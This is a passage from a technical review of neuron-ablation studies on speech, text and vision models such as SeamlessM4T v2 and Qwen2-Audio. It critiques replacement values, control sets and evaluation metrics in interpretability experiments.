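In later versions of their paper, Nakai and colleagues track language-selective neurons across decoding steps during translation into English. At step 1, the top 1,000 neurons for German speech are mainly in self-attention. At later steps (step 6 in one revision, step 11 in the latest), they are mainly in the key, value and output projections of cross-attention. Nakai and colleagues interpret this as a shift from processing driven by the encoder to processing driven by the tokens already generated.

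That interpretation fits poorly with the components involved. At step 1, the decoder's own tokens are the same for every example, so any self-attention neuron that separates German from Japanese must be responding to information that cross-attention brought in at an earlier layer. The cross-attention keys and values, which rank highest at later steps, come from the encoder and stay the same at every step, so it is unclear why they rise in the ranking.

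Keys and values may enter the list without changing, because it always has 1,000 places and other neurons can drop out. Suppose 1,500 self-attention neurons have an AP of 0.99 at step 1, and 1,000 keys and values have a constant AP of 0.97. The list at step 1 would consist entirely of self-attention neurons. By step 6, the decoder's vectors also represent the English words of the particular sentence, which vary between examples and obscure the source language. If this lowered the AP of the self-attention neurons to 0.90, the unchanged keys and values would fill the whole list. On this account, Nakai and colleagues are right that the decoder's own state comes to depend more on what it has written, but the keys and values are not evidence of this, because they enter the list only by keeping the source language easy to read.

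Pooling is a second possible explanation. The study defines a step as either the vector at position *t* or the mean of the first *t* vectors. Both definitions require one vector per output token, but cross-attention keys and values have one per *input* position. If the code applied either definition to them, it would record the first slice of the German audio at step 1 and the sixth at step 6, or the average of the first eleven at step 11. The first slice may contain little more than silence or the start of a word, although the encoder gives it some context. The AP of the keys and values would then tend to rise with *t*, even though they don't change between steps.

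One result favours the first explanation. The latest revision adds steps 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the overlap between speech and text neurons hardly changes across them. Nakai and colleagues conclude that the main difference is between the first step and all the others. We would expect a sudden change if the first words of the translation cause it, whereas a longer and longer average should produce a gradual one. The overlap doesn't show where the neurons are, but there is a simple direct check. The AP of any single key or value neuron should be identical at steps 1, 6 and 11. If it isn't, the recording has mixed up input and output positions.

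### Activation magnitude

The January version also analyzes how strongly neurons activate. Nakai and colleagues conclude that decoding from speech concentrates activity in fewer neurons than decoding from text, and that this might make the model more brittle for speech. But they average signed activations, which cannot support that conclusion.

A neuron that alternates between 10 and −10 has a mean of 0, while one that stays at 1 has a mean of 1, so the mean makes the less active neuron look more active. The sign of keys and values is also arbitrary, as the sign reversal above shows, so two copies of the model with exactly the same outputs could have different averages. The inner dimensions of the feed-forward networks don't have this problem if the hook records them after the function that sets negative numbers to zero.

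Absolute values would remove the problem with signs, but their average would still not measure concentration. Four neurons with activations of 4, 0, 0 and 0 have the same mean as four neurons that are all at 1, but only the first group is concentrated. The Gini coefficient of the absolute activations would measure concentration, as would the share of their total that comes from the most active 1% of neurons. Either would have to be calculated separately for each component, because components with generally large activations would otherwise dominate. Until this is done, the claim about concentration in speech is unsupported. A real difference in concentration would help to explain why ablation causes unequal damage.

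### Models without cross-attention

Audio-language models such as Qwen2-Audio process language with only a decoder. The audio encoder's vectors join the text tokens in a single input sequence, and the decoder has no cross-attention layers that bring in the encoder's output again. The difference between audio and text therefore enters only at the decoder's input.

Huang and colleagues searched for modality-specific neurons in Qwen2-Audio and in Qwen2-VL, a related model for images and video. They found most of them in the shallow layers and a few in the final ones, and concluded that the modalities mainly converge early. In the January map of SeamlessM4T v2, speech-selective neurons occur throughout the decoder's depth. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the selected neurons in both studies are close to where the input enters, and in SeamlessM4T v2 it enters at 24 places.

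The search also covered only feed-forward neurons. Lin and colleagues' search in Qwen2.5-Omni, another audio-language model, has the same limit. It covers 530,432 neurons (18,944 in each of 28 layers), more than the SeamlessM4T v2 decoder has in all its components, but none are attention keys or values.

The way Huang and colleagues selected neurons is a reason to be cautious about the shallow peak. Some of their selection rules set quotas for layers, so those rules cannot reveal an uneven distribution across layers. Most of their importance scores also use raw activation values. If activations are generally larger in some layers, those layers will supply more of the selected neurons, whether or not those neurons distinguish audio from text.

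Another of their results does not fit well with the idea that convergence is mostly complete after a few layers. They plotted the model's vectors for recordings of human vocal sounds at each layer using t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions. In deeper layers, parts of the audio cluster stretched towards the text cluster, which suggests that some of the alignment happens late and involves only part of the audio information. This evidence is weak, since t-SNE often distorts the distances between clusters.

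The latest revision of Nakai and colleagues' paper also covers Qwen2-Audio, where the top language-selective neurons for German speech lie in the *late* feed-forward layers at both step 1 and step 11. Attention neurons were also eligible for the ranking. The two results for this model are compatible because one concerns language and the other modality, and they use different scores. The lack of a shift between steps is also consistent with the fixed-list explanation, because Qwen2-Audio has no cross-attention keys and values that could dominate the list once other neurons become less selective. Nobody has yet made the proper counterpart to the January map, a ranking of all of Qwen2-Audio's neurons by how well they separate speech from text.

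## What is a neuron replaced with, and what is the result compared with?

To ablate a neuron, a researcher replaces its activation with another number, because the next component still needs an input. The number should carry no information about the current sentence. Many numbers qualify, but some can damage the model's performance much more than others. The researcher also needs something to compare the damage with, because overwriting enough neurons of any kind will break a model.

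### Five replacements

These are the usual replacement values for a neuron *j*. The reference inputs are the *N* examples the researcher chooses for computing the value.

| Replacement | Number written into neuron *j* |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | (1/N) Σₓ aⱼ(x) over the reference inputs |
| Median | medianₓ aⱼ(x) over the reference inputs |
| Resampled | aⱼ(x′), for one reference input x′ drawn at random |
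| Optimal constant | the *v* that minimises (1/N) Σₓ L( f(x; aⱼ = v), f(x) ) |

In the last row, f(x) is the model's normal output, f(x; aⱼ = v) is its output when the neuron's activation is set to *v*, and L measures the difference between the two. Li and Janson (2024) proposed this replacement in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. No formula gives the best *v* directly, so they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

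Some components add their output to the vector passed from layer to layer. Replacing that output with zero is the same as deleting the component, and replacing it with its mean is the same as putting a fixed bias in the component's place, as García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. They wanted smaller models, so deletion was a natural test. It is a less natural test of what information a component carries, because later layers may rely on the component's usual output even if that output never changes. Deleting the component then damages the model although no information is lost.

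### A neuron at +2 for speech and −2 for text

Suppose a neuron's activation lies between 1.8 and 2.2 at every position of 1,000 spoken sentences, and between −2.2 and −1.8 at every position of their written versions, so that it perfectly separates speech from text. The table shows what each replacement does while the model processes speech.

| Replacement | Number written | Shift | Effect on the neuron |
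|---|---|---|---|
| Speech median | 2 | 0.2 at most | almost none |
| Text median | −2 | about −4 | takes its usual state for text |
| Zero | 0 | about −2 | takes a state it never has |
| Mean of speech and text together | 0 | about −2 | same as zero |
| Resampled from speech and text | about 2 or −2, equally often | about 0 or −4 | unchanged half the time, text-like the other half |

Replacing the neuron with its speech median removes almost nothing, because its value hardly varies within speech. Replacing it with its text median is steering, because this pushes the neuron towards the other class. The optimal constant depends on the reference inputs. If they are all speech, the constant will be near 2 and the ablation will do almost no damage. That result shows that the model can distinguish spoken sentences without this neuron, but it leaves open whether the decoder uses the neuron to distinguish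 speech from text.

Zero can do harm even if the decoder makes no use of that difference. Suppose that two later neurons read this one as

p = max(0, a − 1) and q = max(0, −a − 1)

and that everything after them depends only on p + q. With *a* at 2, p is 1 and q is 0. With *a* at −2, p is 0 and q is 1. The sum is 1 either way, so the output is the same for speech and text. A researcher could write 2 into the neuron for every input, or −2 for every input, and nothing would change. Writing 0 makes the sum 0, which never happened in training, and the output may go badly wrong. The neuron would then look essential to processing speech, although the model had no use for what it encodes.

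Li and Janson call the loss of information *deletion* and the harm done by the replacement itself *spoofing*. Spoofing can make the model process the input as if it were a different one, or put the model in a state that no training input produced. If two replacements are both unrelated to the input, they delete the same information, so any difference in damage must come from spoofing. This is the argument for using the optimal constant, which does the least damage of all such replacements. Random replacements can't do less damage on average, because their expected damage is an average of the damage done by different constants, which can't be lower than the damage done by the best one.

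Li and Janson measured how large the difference is in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". They ablated attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time. For the median component, replacing the output with the optimal constant did 33% as much damage as replacing it with the mean, 18% as much as resampling it, and 11% as much as setting it to zero. On this task, most of the damage that the common methods measure comes from the replacement value. Replacing a single neuron is a much smaller change than replacing a whole component, but experiments on speech and text overwrite a thousand or more neurons at once.

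The choice of replacement also affects which components look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from an input that differs only in the relevant respect (here, the same sentence with different names). The rank correlation was 0.91 for the optimal constant, 0.83 for both the mean and resampling, and 0.59 for zero.

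Counterfactual ablation would suit speech and text well, because a spoken sentence pairs naturally with its written form. The replacement activations would come from an input with the same meaning and a different modality. But the spoken form has many more positions than the written one, so the positions don't match one to one and researchers can't apply the method directly to cross-attention keys and values. It could work for the rest of the decoder, where positions are output tokens, if researchers feed the same English translation into both runs.

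Setting each neuron to a typical value can still put the model as a whole in an atypical state. Kojima and colleagues set more and more language-selective neurons to typical values. The share of text in the target language generally rose until they had set between 1,000 and 10,000 neurons. Beyond that, the quality of the text fell, and eventually the model stopped producing coherent sentences.

### The median of what?

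Kojima and colleagues say their steering values are medians over texts in the target language. In the example above, this corresponds to setting a neuron to its text median while the model processes speech.

Nakai and colleagues adopted the median for SeamlessM4T v2. The later version of their study describes the replacements as medians "estimated from corresponding activation distributions". That version uses them only for steering, so the phrase most naturally means medians over the target language. But the January version uses nearly the same wording for its ablation of modality-selective neurons. There, the "corresponding" distribution for a speech-selective neuron could be its activations for speech, for text, or for both together.

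The January code builds on that of Kojima and colleagues, who replace a neuron's activation with its median over the positive class. If the positive class is speech, the experiment sets speech-selective neurons to their median activation on speech. This barely changes the example neuron's activation on spoken input but shifts it by 4 on written input. The experiment would therefore be a weak test of whether speech processing depends on the neuron being in its speech state.

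A median over speech and text together can depend on the software used and on small changes in the number of examples. With 1,000 examples of each, the two middle values for the example neuron are the highest text value and the lowest speech value, about −1.8 and 1.8. NumPy, a common Python library, averages them and returns 0. PyTorch's median function returns the lower one, which is a text value here but would be a speech value for a neuron that is higher for text. One extra spoken sentence would also move the example neuron's median to 1.8.

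### Keys and values respond differently

Almost all the modality-selective neurons in the January map are cross-attention keys and values. For keys, replacing a neuron with zero, the speech median, the text median or the optimal constant gives exactly the same output. When a hook writes the same number *c* into one dimension of every key in a sentence, that dimension adds the same amount to every position's score, so the attention weights don't depend on *c*.

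A badly chosen *c* therefore can't steer the model or put it in an odd state when a key neuron is ablated. The ablation removes only the differences between positions, which help determine where the decoder attends. This also provides a way to test the code, because changing *c* for a set of key neurons should not change the output, apart from rounding. If it does, the hook is in the wrong place or misses some positions.

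For values the replacement number does matter, because a number shared by all positions reaches the output projection unchanged for every token the model writes. That number may be typical of speech, of text or of neither. Even a well-chosen median removes variation between positions. For example, a value neuron that varies between 0 and 4 across a spoken sentence may average 2, and writing 2 everywhere erases that variation. If the January experiment used the speech median, any damage to speech would come mainly from losing this variation, which may reflect the words of the sentence and have little to do with modality.

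### Does the conclusion survive a different replacement?

Few studies of speech and text try more than one replacement. Huang and colleagues normally set their modality-specific neurons to 0, but also tried −0.1 and the lowest activation in the layer. Performance depended heavily on the choice. Setting these neurons to a slightly negative number lowered it, but setting randomly chosen neurons below zero did not.

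They take this as indirect evidence that the selected neurons matter for their modality. It does suggest that those neurons influence the output more than random ones, since changing the replacement value from 0 to −0.1 shifts every neuron by the same amount. But neither value carries information about the input. By Li and Janson's argument, the extra damage must therefore be spoofing, so it is evidence that the output is sensitive to these neurons, not of what they encode. The layer minimum is an especially odd choice, because it may lie far outside the range of most neurons in the layer.

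*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied circuits, the small sets of components responsible for particular tasks, in text-only language models. It replaced ablated components with zero, then repeated the experiments with the mean and reached the same conclusions. Those conclusions come from comparing one ablated set with another. Spoofing affects both sets, so a difference between them may remain even when neither measurement of damage is accurate by itself.

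The same check would not be very informative for neurons that separate speech from text. The example neuron's mean activation over speech and text is 0, so zero ablation and mean ablation are identical. Replacing its activation with the speech median in one run and the text median in another would be more useful. If performance on spoken input drops only with the text median, the drop comes from pushing the neuron towards text. If it drops equally with both, the cause is something both replacements share, such as the loss of variation between positions.

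### Control sets

Each control rules out a different explanation for the damage.

| Comparison | Explanation it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random neurons, equal in number | overwriting any neurons would do as much | the selected neurons may lie in more important components |
| Matched random neurons, from the same layers and components | their location explains the damage | the random neurons may be selective too |
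| Mid-ranked neurons, with AP near the middle of the ranking | neurons that barely separate the classes would do as much | they may lie elsewhere or be less active |
| Neurons selective for another class | any strongly selective neurons would do as much | the other class may depend on fewer neurons |
| The same neurons, tested on unrelated tasks | the model needs these neurons for everything | the tasks may differ in difficulty |

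Neurons drawn uniformly at random are a poor comparison for the January map. Only about a tenth of them would be cross-attention keys and values, while almost all the selected neurons are. The decoder receives the input only through cross-attention, so ablating the selected neurons could easily do more damage than ablating the random ones, whatever the selected neurons encode. The January version sometimes describes its random neurons as matched, but it draws them uniformly. The later version draws them from the same layers and components as the selected neurons.

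Lin and colleagues tested whether the neurons' location explained their results in Qwen2.5-Omni. Between 48% and 73% of the neurons they had selected for each emotion were in the last quarter of the layers, whereas their random neurons came from all layers. When they steered the model towards an emotion, the selected neurons raised the share of answers naming it by 17 to 38 percentage points more than the random ones did. The difference was still 17 to 35 points when they matched the random neurons to the selected ones layer by layer. The selected neurons had a larger effect than all five matched sets for all five emotions, which would happen by chance once in 7,776 times. Location evidently explains little of the steering effect, but they did not run this check for ablation.

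Matching brings a different problem when the classes are speech and text, because so many keys and values may separate the two perfectly that a random draw from them would consist largely of modality-selective neurons. Ablating the random set might then do as much damage as ablating the selected set, even if the decoder relied heavily on the difference between speech and text. The best comparison would be keys and values from the same layers with an AP near chance, if there are enough of them. Mid-ranked neurons from the whole decoder are unsuitable because many would come from components further from the input.

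Even when a control has the same number of neurons, their activations may change less. Suppose a mid-ranked neuron has a median activation of 0.5 for both speech and text. Replacing its activation during speech with its text median hardly changes it, while the activation of the neuron in the example changes by 4. Replacing the control neurons' activations would therefore do little damage, however important those neurons were. This problem applies to the steering experiments in the later version of Nakai and colleagues' study if, as seems likely, they also set the control neurons to target-language medians. It also affects Huang and colleagues' random control, because neurons with high activations tend to rank higher on several of their scores, and those activations change more when set to zero. Researchers could avoid this by also matching the size of the change, relative to each neuron's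 normal variation.

A set of neurons can matter more than random neurons without being specific to one task. Li and Subramani found circuits of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks for six tasks. Ablating most of these circuits did more damage than ablating the same number of random components of the same type. They also compared the drop in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit with the average drop from ablating the other five. The difference was 0.7 percentage points, but it was 29.4 points for circuits made of single feed-forward neurons. With a second way of finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points for the larger components and 26.8 for single neurons. The larger components mattered to almost any task, which a comparison with random components could not have shown.

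Speech and text alone provide no real "other class" for comparison, because text-selective neurons are mostly speech-selective neurons with the sign reversed. Language-selective keys and values could be used instead. If overwriting them hurt speech translation as much as overwriting modality-selective ones, the damage would not be specific to modality.

Lin and colleagues zeroed the neurons for emotion, then tested the model on recognising emotions, animal sounds, the speaker's gender and the spoken language. All four tasks need audio, so this comparison can distinguish damage to emotion recognition from damage to audio processing in general, but it can't show whether text processing would suffer too. They also counted answers that named none of the options, which would suggest that the model had broken down. There were almost none at the point where accuracy began to fall. In translation,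 the equivalent would be to count empty or endlessly repeating outputs separately from wrong translations.

For modality-selective neurons, the closest control task is translating the written form of the same sentences. The comparison is fair only if the replacement changes the neuron's activation equally for both inputs. The speech median shifts the example neuron by 4 for text and hardly at all for speech, and the text median does the opposite. A researcher could therefore make the ablation seem to affect either input more by choosing the median. Replacing the activation with zero shifts it by 2 for both inputs, which makes the comparison symmetric here, even though the neuron never takes that value.

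Another control changes the examples used to select the neurons. Lin and colleagues' written descriptions contained the label itself, so the selected neurons might have encoded the word *angry* rather than the emotion. They selected neurons again using synonyms such as *furious*. Ablating the new sets lowered accuracy on emotions by 8% to 16%, close to the original 9% to 19% and well above the 2% to 4% for random neurons. A similar control could test whether the SeamlessM4T study's results depend on its single synthetic voice, by selecting neurons once with that voice and once with human recordings, then comparing how much ablating each set harms performance.

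### Which positions to overwrite

A neuron has an activation at every position, and the researcher can overwrite all of them or only some. In a decoder-only model, the audio, the question and the answer all pass through the same neurons. Overwriting the activations at every position may therefore impair how the model processes the question as well as the audio.

Lin and colleagues tested this with the emotion neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni. They measured the decline onset, the smallest number of zeroed neurons at which accuracy has fallen by more than 10% and stays down as more are zeroed.

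| Positions overwritten | Onset for emotion | Onset for the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,618 | 71,812 |
| Audio only | 12,804 | 189,409 |

Emotion recognition still failed long before the other tasks, so the selected neurons matter at the audio positions. But it took about eight times as many neurons to make it fail, and the ratio between the two onsets fell from 44 to 15. These figures are rough because Lin and colleagues tested only a limited set of neuron counts. Resampling the test questions gave a range of 133 to 5,996 for the first onset, and 12,804 is well above that, so the shift is probably real.

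The shift has two possible explanations. Overwriting the question's positions may have had the side effect of confusing the model about what it was supposed to answer. Or attention may already have carried information about the emotion from the audio to the question's positions, where the same neurons kept using it. In that case, ablating the neurons only at audio positions leaves part of the relevant computation intact and underestimates how much the model depends on them. Overwriting only the question's positions would help distinguish the two explanations, especially with a check of whether performance on the other tasks also fell.

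In SeamlessM4T v2, the choice of component partly determines the choice of position. The model computes the cross-attention keys and values only once per input, so a hook on them affects every token the model generates. To ablate them only at the sixth step, a researcher would have to change the stored copy for that step and then restore it.

Overwriting the other neurons at every step lets errors build up. One wrong word changes the decoder's input for all later words, so a small disturbance at the start can ruin a whole translation. Feeding the decoder the correct translation and measuring the probability of each next word would show the damage at every step without this accumulation. It would also show whether neurons selected at step 6 matter mainly around step 6, which an intervention throughout the sentence can't reveal.

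## What happened when modality-selective neurons were ablated?

In the January version of their study, Nakai and colleagues overwrote sets of neurons in the decoder of SeamlessM4T v2 and measured how well the model still translated into English. They tested translation from speech and from text separately, generating 100 translations for each source language and task. The sets ranged from *k* = 500 to *k* = 5,000 neurons and contained either modality-selective or language-selective neurons, with neurons drawn uniformly at random as the baseline.

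They scored each translation against a reference with a mix of two standard measures:

score = 0.6 × BLEU + 0.4 × chrF

BLEU measures how many short word sequences the translation shares with the reference, and chrF does the same for short sequences of characters. Both run from 0 to 100. A translation with a BLEU of 30 and a chrF of 55 would have a combined score of 40.

### Translation from text failed first

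Nakai and colleagues plot the scores and describe them in words, without giving numbers.

| Neurons overwritten | Translation from text | Translation from speech |
|---|---|---|
| Language-selective | little harm up to 5,000 | little harm up to 5,000 |
| Uniformly random | substantial fall by 2,500 | still close to the language-selective sets at 2,500 |
| Modality-selective | collapse at 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 | similar fall, but only at larger counts |

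The first row covers three kinds of neurons: those selective for a language within speech or within text, those selective for a language across both, and those selective for a single combination of language and modality, such as German speech. Ablating each kind gave about the same scores.

The most striking result is that ablating 1,000 neurons, only 0.2% of the decoder, made text translation collapse, while ablating random sets of that size did not yet do much damage. The true number may be 2,000, because an appendix mentions replacing that many neurons, which would fit taking 1,000 from each end of the ranking. The two ends of the modality ranking are the speech-selective and text-selective neurons, so the experiment may have overwritten both kinds at once.

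### Are selective neurons outside the core computation?

Nakai and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons handle particular languages or modalities and mostly lie outside the model's core computation, whereas ablating random sets damages more and more of that core. They consider the modality-selective neurons an exception because these sit in so few cross-attention components that overwriting the neurons severely damages those components and, in turn, everything that relies on them.

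The paper uses location to explain why ablating one selective set did harm, but not to explain the results for the random sets, though it could explain those too. Based on the inventory given earlier, 5,000 neurons drawn uniformly would include about 750 outputs of layer normalisation and about 750 final outputs of attention and feed-forward components. Each layer-normalisation output feeds every neuron in the next calculation, which in a feed-forward network means 8,192 inner dimensions, whereas a query neuron affects only the attention scores of one head. The final outputs go straight into the vector that all later layers use. If the language-selective sets contained fewer neurons of these kinds, ablating them would do less harm, whatever they encode.

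There is some evidence against this for text. The language-selective neurons had a Gini coefficient of 0.607 for text-to-text translation and 0.774 for speech-to-text, compared with an estimated 0.54 for a random draw, so the text set was spread almost as evenly as a random one. But two equally spread sets can still favour different components. A random control matched by layer and component would have settled the question.

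Another possible explanation is the replacement value. If a language-selective neuron's activation is steady on German, replacing it with its German median during translation from German changes little. But a neuron in the random set might stay at 0 on most tokens and rise to 6 on words about the weather. Its median is 0, so the same replacement removes its whole contribution. The inner dimensions of the feed-forward networks, which can't go below zero, make up 40% of the decoder's neurons and so about 40% of a random set. Any that are inactive on more than half of the positions have a median of exactly 0.

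If the medians came from the language being translated, this would be enough to explain why overwriting the language-selective neurons had little effect. That explanation isn't certain, because the ranking uses averages over whole sentences, and a neuron with a very steady average can still vary a lot from one position to the next. Researchers could check by measuring how far the intervention moved the activations in each set. Until someone does, the small effect is weak evidence that the decoder can do without language-selective neurons.

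The replacement value could also explain why text translation failed before speech translation. If the experiment used speech medians in both tasks, it changed the modality-selective neurons' activations much more for text than for speech. Text translation would then collapse early, and speech translation would degrade only when the loss of variation between positions became serious.

If a separate set of neurons was ablated for each task, we would expect the same order from the neurons' locations. The text-selective neurons were concentrated in four layers, while the speech-selective ones were spread over many, so the text run would have lost much more of the cross-attention in any one layer.

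A third possibility is that text translation was more fragile in this experiment, since random ablation also hurt it sooner. Nakai and colleagues infer that text translation depends on a larger set of critical neurons than speech translation does. The difference may instead come from the starting scores. A task that loses a quarter of its score drops 12.5 points if it started at 50, but only 7.5 if it started at 30. Speech translation would start lower if the model misrecognizes words, and lower still if the recordings were cut off at six seconds here as well. Comparing the share of the original score that each task lost would remove this problem.

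### "Comparatively weak"

The limitations section of the January version seems to contradict the results. It describes the effects of ablating modality-selective neurons as "comparatively weak", probably because of redundancy and concentrated activation, and reports clearer differences for neurons selective for a language-modality pair. But the results section reports a collapse after ablating the modality-selective neurons and hardly any harm after ablating the language-modality ones.

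The two statements are easier to reconcile if "effect" means the difference from the random baseline. By that measure, ablating neurons selective for a language-modality pair had a clear effect, because the score stayed high while the random baseline fell. Ablating modality-selective neurons had a weak effect wherever both scores fell together, as they did for text at 2,500 and 5,000 neurons and perhaps for speech at the largest sizes. But this reading doesn't explain text translation at 1,000 neurons, where the score collapsed after ablating the selected neurons but not after ablating random ones.

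Redundancy also does not explain a collapse well. If thousands of keys and values carry the same difference between speech and text, overwriting 1,000 of them should leave plenty of copies, and the decoder should still work. A collapse suggests that those neurons also carried information the others lacked, such as the content of the sentence.

The later version of the study leaves out this experiment, so the ablation result rests on the January version alone, though the omission isn't a retraction. The January version also concludes that cross-attention is a central mechanism for reconciling speech and text. The causal part of that conclusion depends on the ablation, because the recordings show only where the two inputs differ.

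### Zeroing 2% of neurons in Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2-VL

Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on two decoder-only models. They zeroed the 2% of feed-forward neurons that scored highest for the modalities in a given dataset. Qwen2-Audio's average over three tests fell from 0.69 to 0.31, and Qwen2-VL's average over six scores fell from 0.56 to 0.24. Zeroing random sets of the same size had no noticeable effect.

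Both figures are the worst case. Huang and colleagues made a separate list of neurons, or mask, from every combination of their datasets, which gave seven masks for Qwen2-Audio and 15 for Qwen2-VL. Ablating the neurons in the other masks left averages of 0.34 to 0.41 for Qwen2-Audio and 0.25 to 0.51 for Qwen2-VL.

The averages also don't show what kind of ability the models lost. The tests for Qwen2-Audio were MMLU (answering written exam questions with four options), LibriSpeech (transcribing audiobook recordings) and VocalSound (identifying a recording as a laugh, sigh, cough, sneeze, sniff or cleared throat).

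| Data used to choose the neurons | MMLU | LibriSpeech | VocalSound | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons zeroed | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| MMLU | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| LibriSpeech | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| VocalSound | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Qwen2-Audio scored 0.01 on MMLU after ablation of neurons chosen with audio data. MMLU contains no audio, so a model that had lost only its ability to process audio would still score 0.40, and random guessing would score about 0.25. Qwen2-Audio must therefore have almost never given a usable answer, unless it was somehow systematically choosing wrong ones.

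With the neurons chosen from LibriSpeech set to zero, the model still scored 0.85 on LibriSpeech transcription. Only the mask made from written exam questions badly damaged transcription, and it produced the headline figure of 0.31. If these neurons were specific to their modality, the LibriSpeech mask should have done the damage instead.

The model could still write out most of what it heard, so it had not lost all its language either. The ablation seems to have damaged something narrower, perhaps the ability to follow instructions or answer in the required form. VocalSound also requires the model to choose from a list. With the two single-dataset audio masks, the model's VocalSound score fell to between 0.15 and 0.19, about what it would get by guessing among six options. It would score the same if it couldn't recognise coughs and sneezes, but that wouldn't explain the MMLU result.

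One reason for this pattern may be that the "audio" masks also covered other modalities. By default, Huang and colleagues zeroed the neurons for all modalities together, and a LibriSpeech example contains a written instruction and special tokens that mark where each part begins and ends, as well as audio. They treat these tokens as a separate modality, so a mask made from LibriSpeech also includes neurons chosen for text and for special tokens, which every task uses.

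In one experiment with Qwen2-VL, Huang and colleagues zeroed the neurons for text, markers and images, separately and in combination. Image captioning got worse as they zeroed neurons for more modalities. But they measured only captioning, so we can't tell from this experiment whether zeroing the image neurons would also have hurt performance on a text-only task.

Their best evidence for a modality-specific effect is a change in attention. In a test on 100 captioning examples, when they zeroed the neurons for one modality, the last token attended less to that modality's tokens. This suggests that the neurons influence how much the model draws on each kind of input. It doesn't show that this change caused the lower scores, since other kinds of damage can also shift attention.

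The random control was probably run on only one test, TextVQA, which has questions about the writing in photographs. Performance after ablating random sets of neurons was about 0.90, which matches Qwen2-VL's normal accuracy on TextVQA and none of the other normal scores. Qwen2-Audio may therefore not have had a random control.

The pattern in Qwen2-VL is less extreme. Its MMLU score never fell below 0.41, which is better than chance, but the damage still did not follow modality. The mask made from questions about videos lowered the score on TextVQA, a visual test, from 0.90 to 0.38, a loss of 58%. It also lowered the score on MMLU, a written test, from 0.69 to 0.44, a loss of 57% of its margin above chance.

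The mask made from image captions severely impaired captioning. One measure of how closely the model's captions matched the reference captions in meaning fell from 0.79 to 0.14. But the model could evidently still process images, since it scored 0.80 on TextVQA, which requires reading signs and labels in photographs, and answered questions about videos as well as before.

### A few neurons that everything depends on

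Even if ablating selected neurons does far more damage than ablating random ones, the selected neurons may not be specific to one modality. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, found the same contrast while looking for neurons that matter for all inputs. They studied two models that describe images, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. In LLaVA, they ranked neurons by the size of their activations. Zeroing the top five in one part of the language model's feed-forward networks reduced its output to end markers or repeated strings, whether or not the input included an image. Zeroing random sets of the same size had negligible effects.

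InstructBLIP reached the same state only after more neurons were ablated, between 1,200 and 3,100 for nine of ten kinds of object. That is at most 0.9% of the feed-forward neurons in its language model. Huang and colleagues zeroed 2%, and several of their scores also rank neurons with large activations higher, so their masks could easily have included neurons of this kind. That would explain why a mask made from recordings ruined performance on a written exam, though nobody has checked for such neurons in Qwen2-Audio.

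Critical neurons of this sort are less likely to explain the slow decline from ablating random sets in SeamlessM4T v2. A random draw of 5,000 neurons from its decoder has about a 5% chance of including at least one of any particular five. A steady decline suggests that many neurons are moderately important.

Lu and colleagues also describe what happens when a model loses a modality. In what they call perceptual failure, the model writes fluently about the wrong thing, for example describing a cat when shown a car. They detect this with the CLIP score, which measures how well a description fits the image, and perplexity, which rises when the model predicts words poorly. When they zeroed 17,500 neurons in LLaVA's vision encoder, the CLIP score for pictures of dogs fell from 30 to 22, about the same as for a randomly paired image and text, while perplexity rose only from 2.2 to 7.3. When they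 zeroed the five critical neurons in the language model, perplexity rose to about 8,800.

CLIP score and perplexity don't replace reading the output. As Lu and colleagues zeroed the critical neurons one after another, the CLIP score fell from 31 to 21 before perplexity changed much. The text already contained nonsense words by then, so the model was losing its ability to write rather than its ability to interpret images.

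The collapse in SeamlessM4T v2 is ambiguous in the same way. Its decoder receives the input only through cross-attention, so damage there might leave it writing fluent English unrelated to the source sentence. The damage might instead make the decoder repeat one word until it reached the length limit. BLEU would be close to zero in both cases. Fluent but unrelated English would be evidence that the neurons carry the source sentence to the decoder, while repetition would suggest that the overwritten values had pushed the decoder into a state where it couldn't generate normal text.

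### What a modality-specific deficit would have to look like

In SeamlessM4T v2, overwriting speech-selective neurons would have to damage translation from speech much more than translation of the same sentences from text. The model would also have to keep writing proper English. Because the two tasks start from different scores and differ in general fragility, the damage should be measured as the share of the original score lost, *r*, and compared with a control set:

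specificity = [r(speech, selected) − r(speech, control)] − [r(text, selected) − r(text, control)]

Suppose ablating the selected neurons lowers the speech translation score by 60% and the text translation score by 20%, while ablating matched random neurons lowers each score by 15%. The specificity is then (0.60 − 0.15) − (0.20 − 0.15) = 0.40. A result near 0 would mean general damage, and a negative result would mean a deficit specific to text.

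By this measure, the January result at 1,000 neurons looks like a large deficit specific to text. It is the closest either study comes to a modality-specific deficit, and it would be worth repeating. For the result to count, the repeat would need to overwrite the same neurons in both tasks, using replacement values typical of each task's input. The control would need to be cross-attention keys and values from the same layers. If text translation collapsed under those conditions while speech translation stayed intact, it would be hard to explain the difference by location or by the replacement value.

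If the audio neurons in Qwen2-Audio were selective for audio, zeroing them would push the LibriSpeech score towards zero and the VocalSound score towards 0.17, while MMLU stayed near 0.40. Instead, applying the mask made from LibriSpeech reduced the transcription score by only about a tenth and removed nearly all of the MMLU score. For Qwen2-VL, selective ablation would lower scores on the image and video tests while MMLU stayed near 0.69.

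A text-specific deficit is harder to define in these models because every task includes a written instruction and a written answer. A model that fails at MMLU while still transcribing speech comes close to showing one, but it may have lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, whether written or spoken. If it answered the same questions correctly when they were read aloud, the deficit would be specific to text input.

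## How does the number of neurons change the conclusion?

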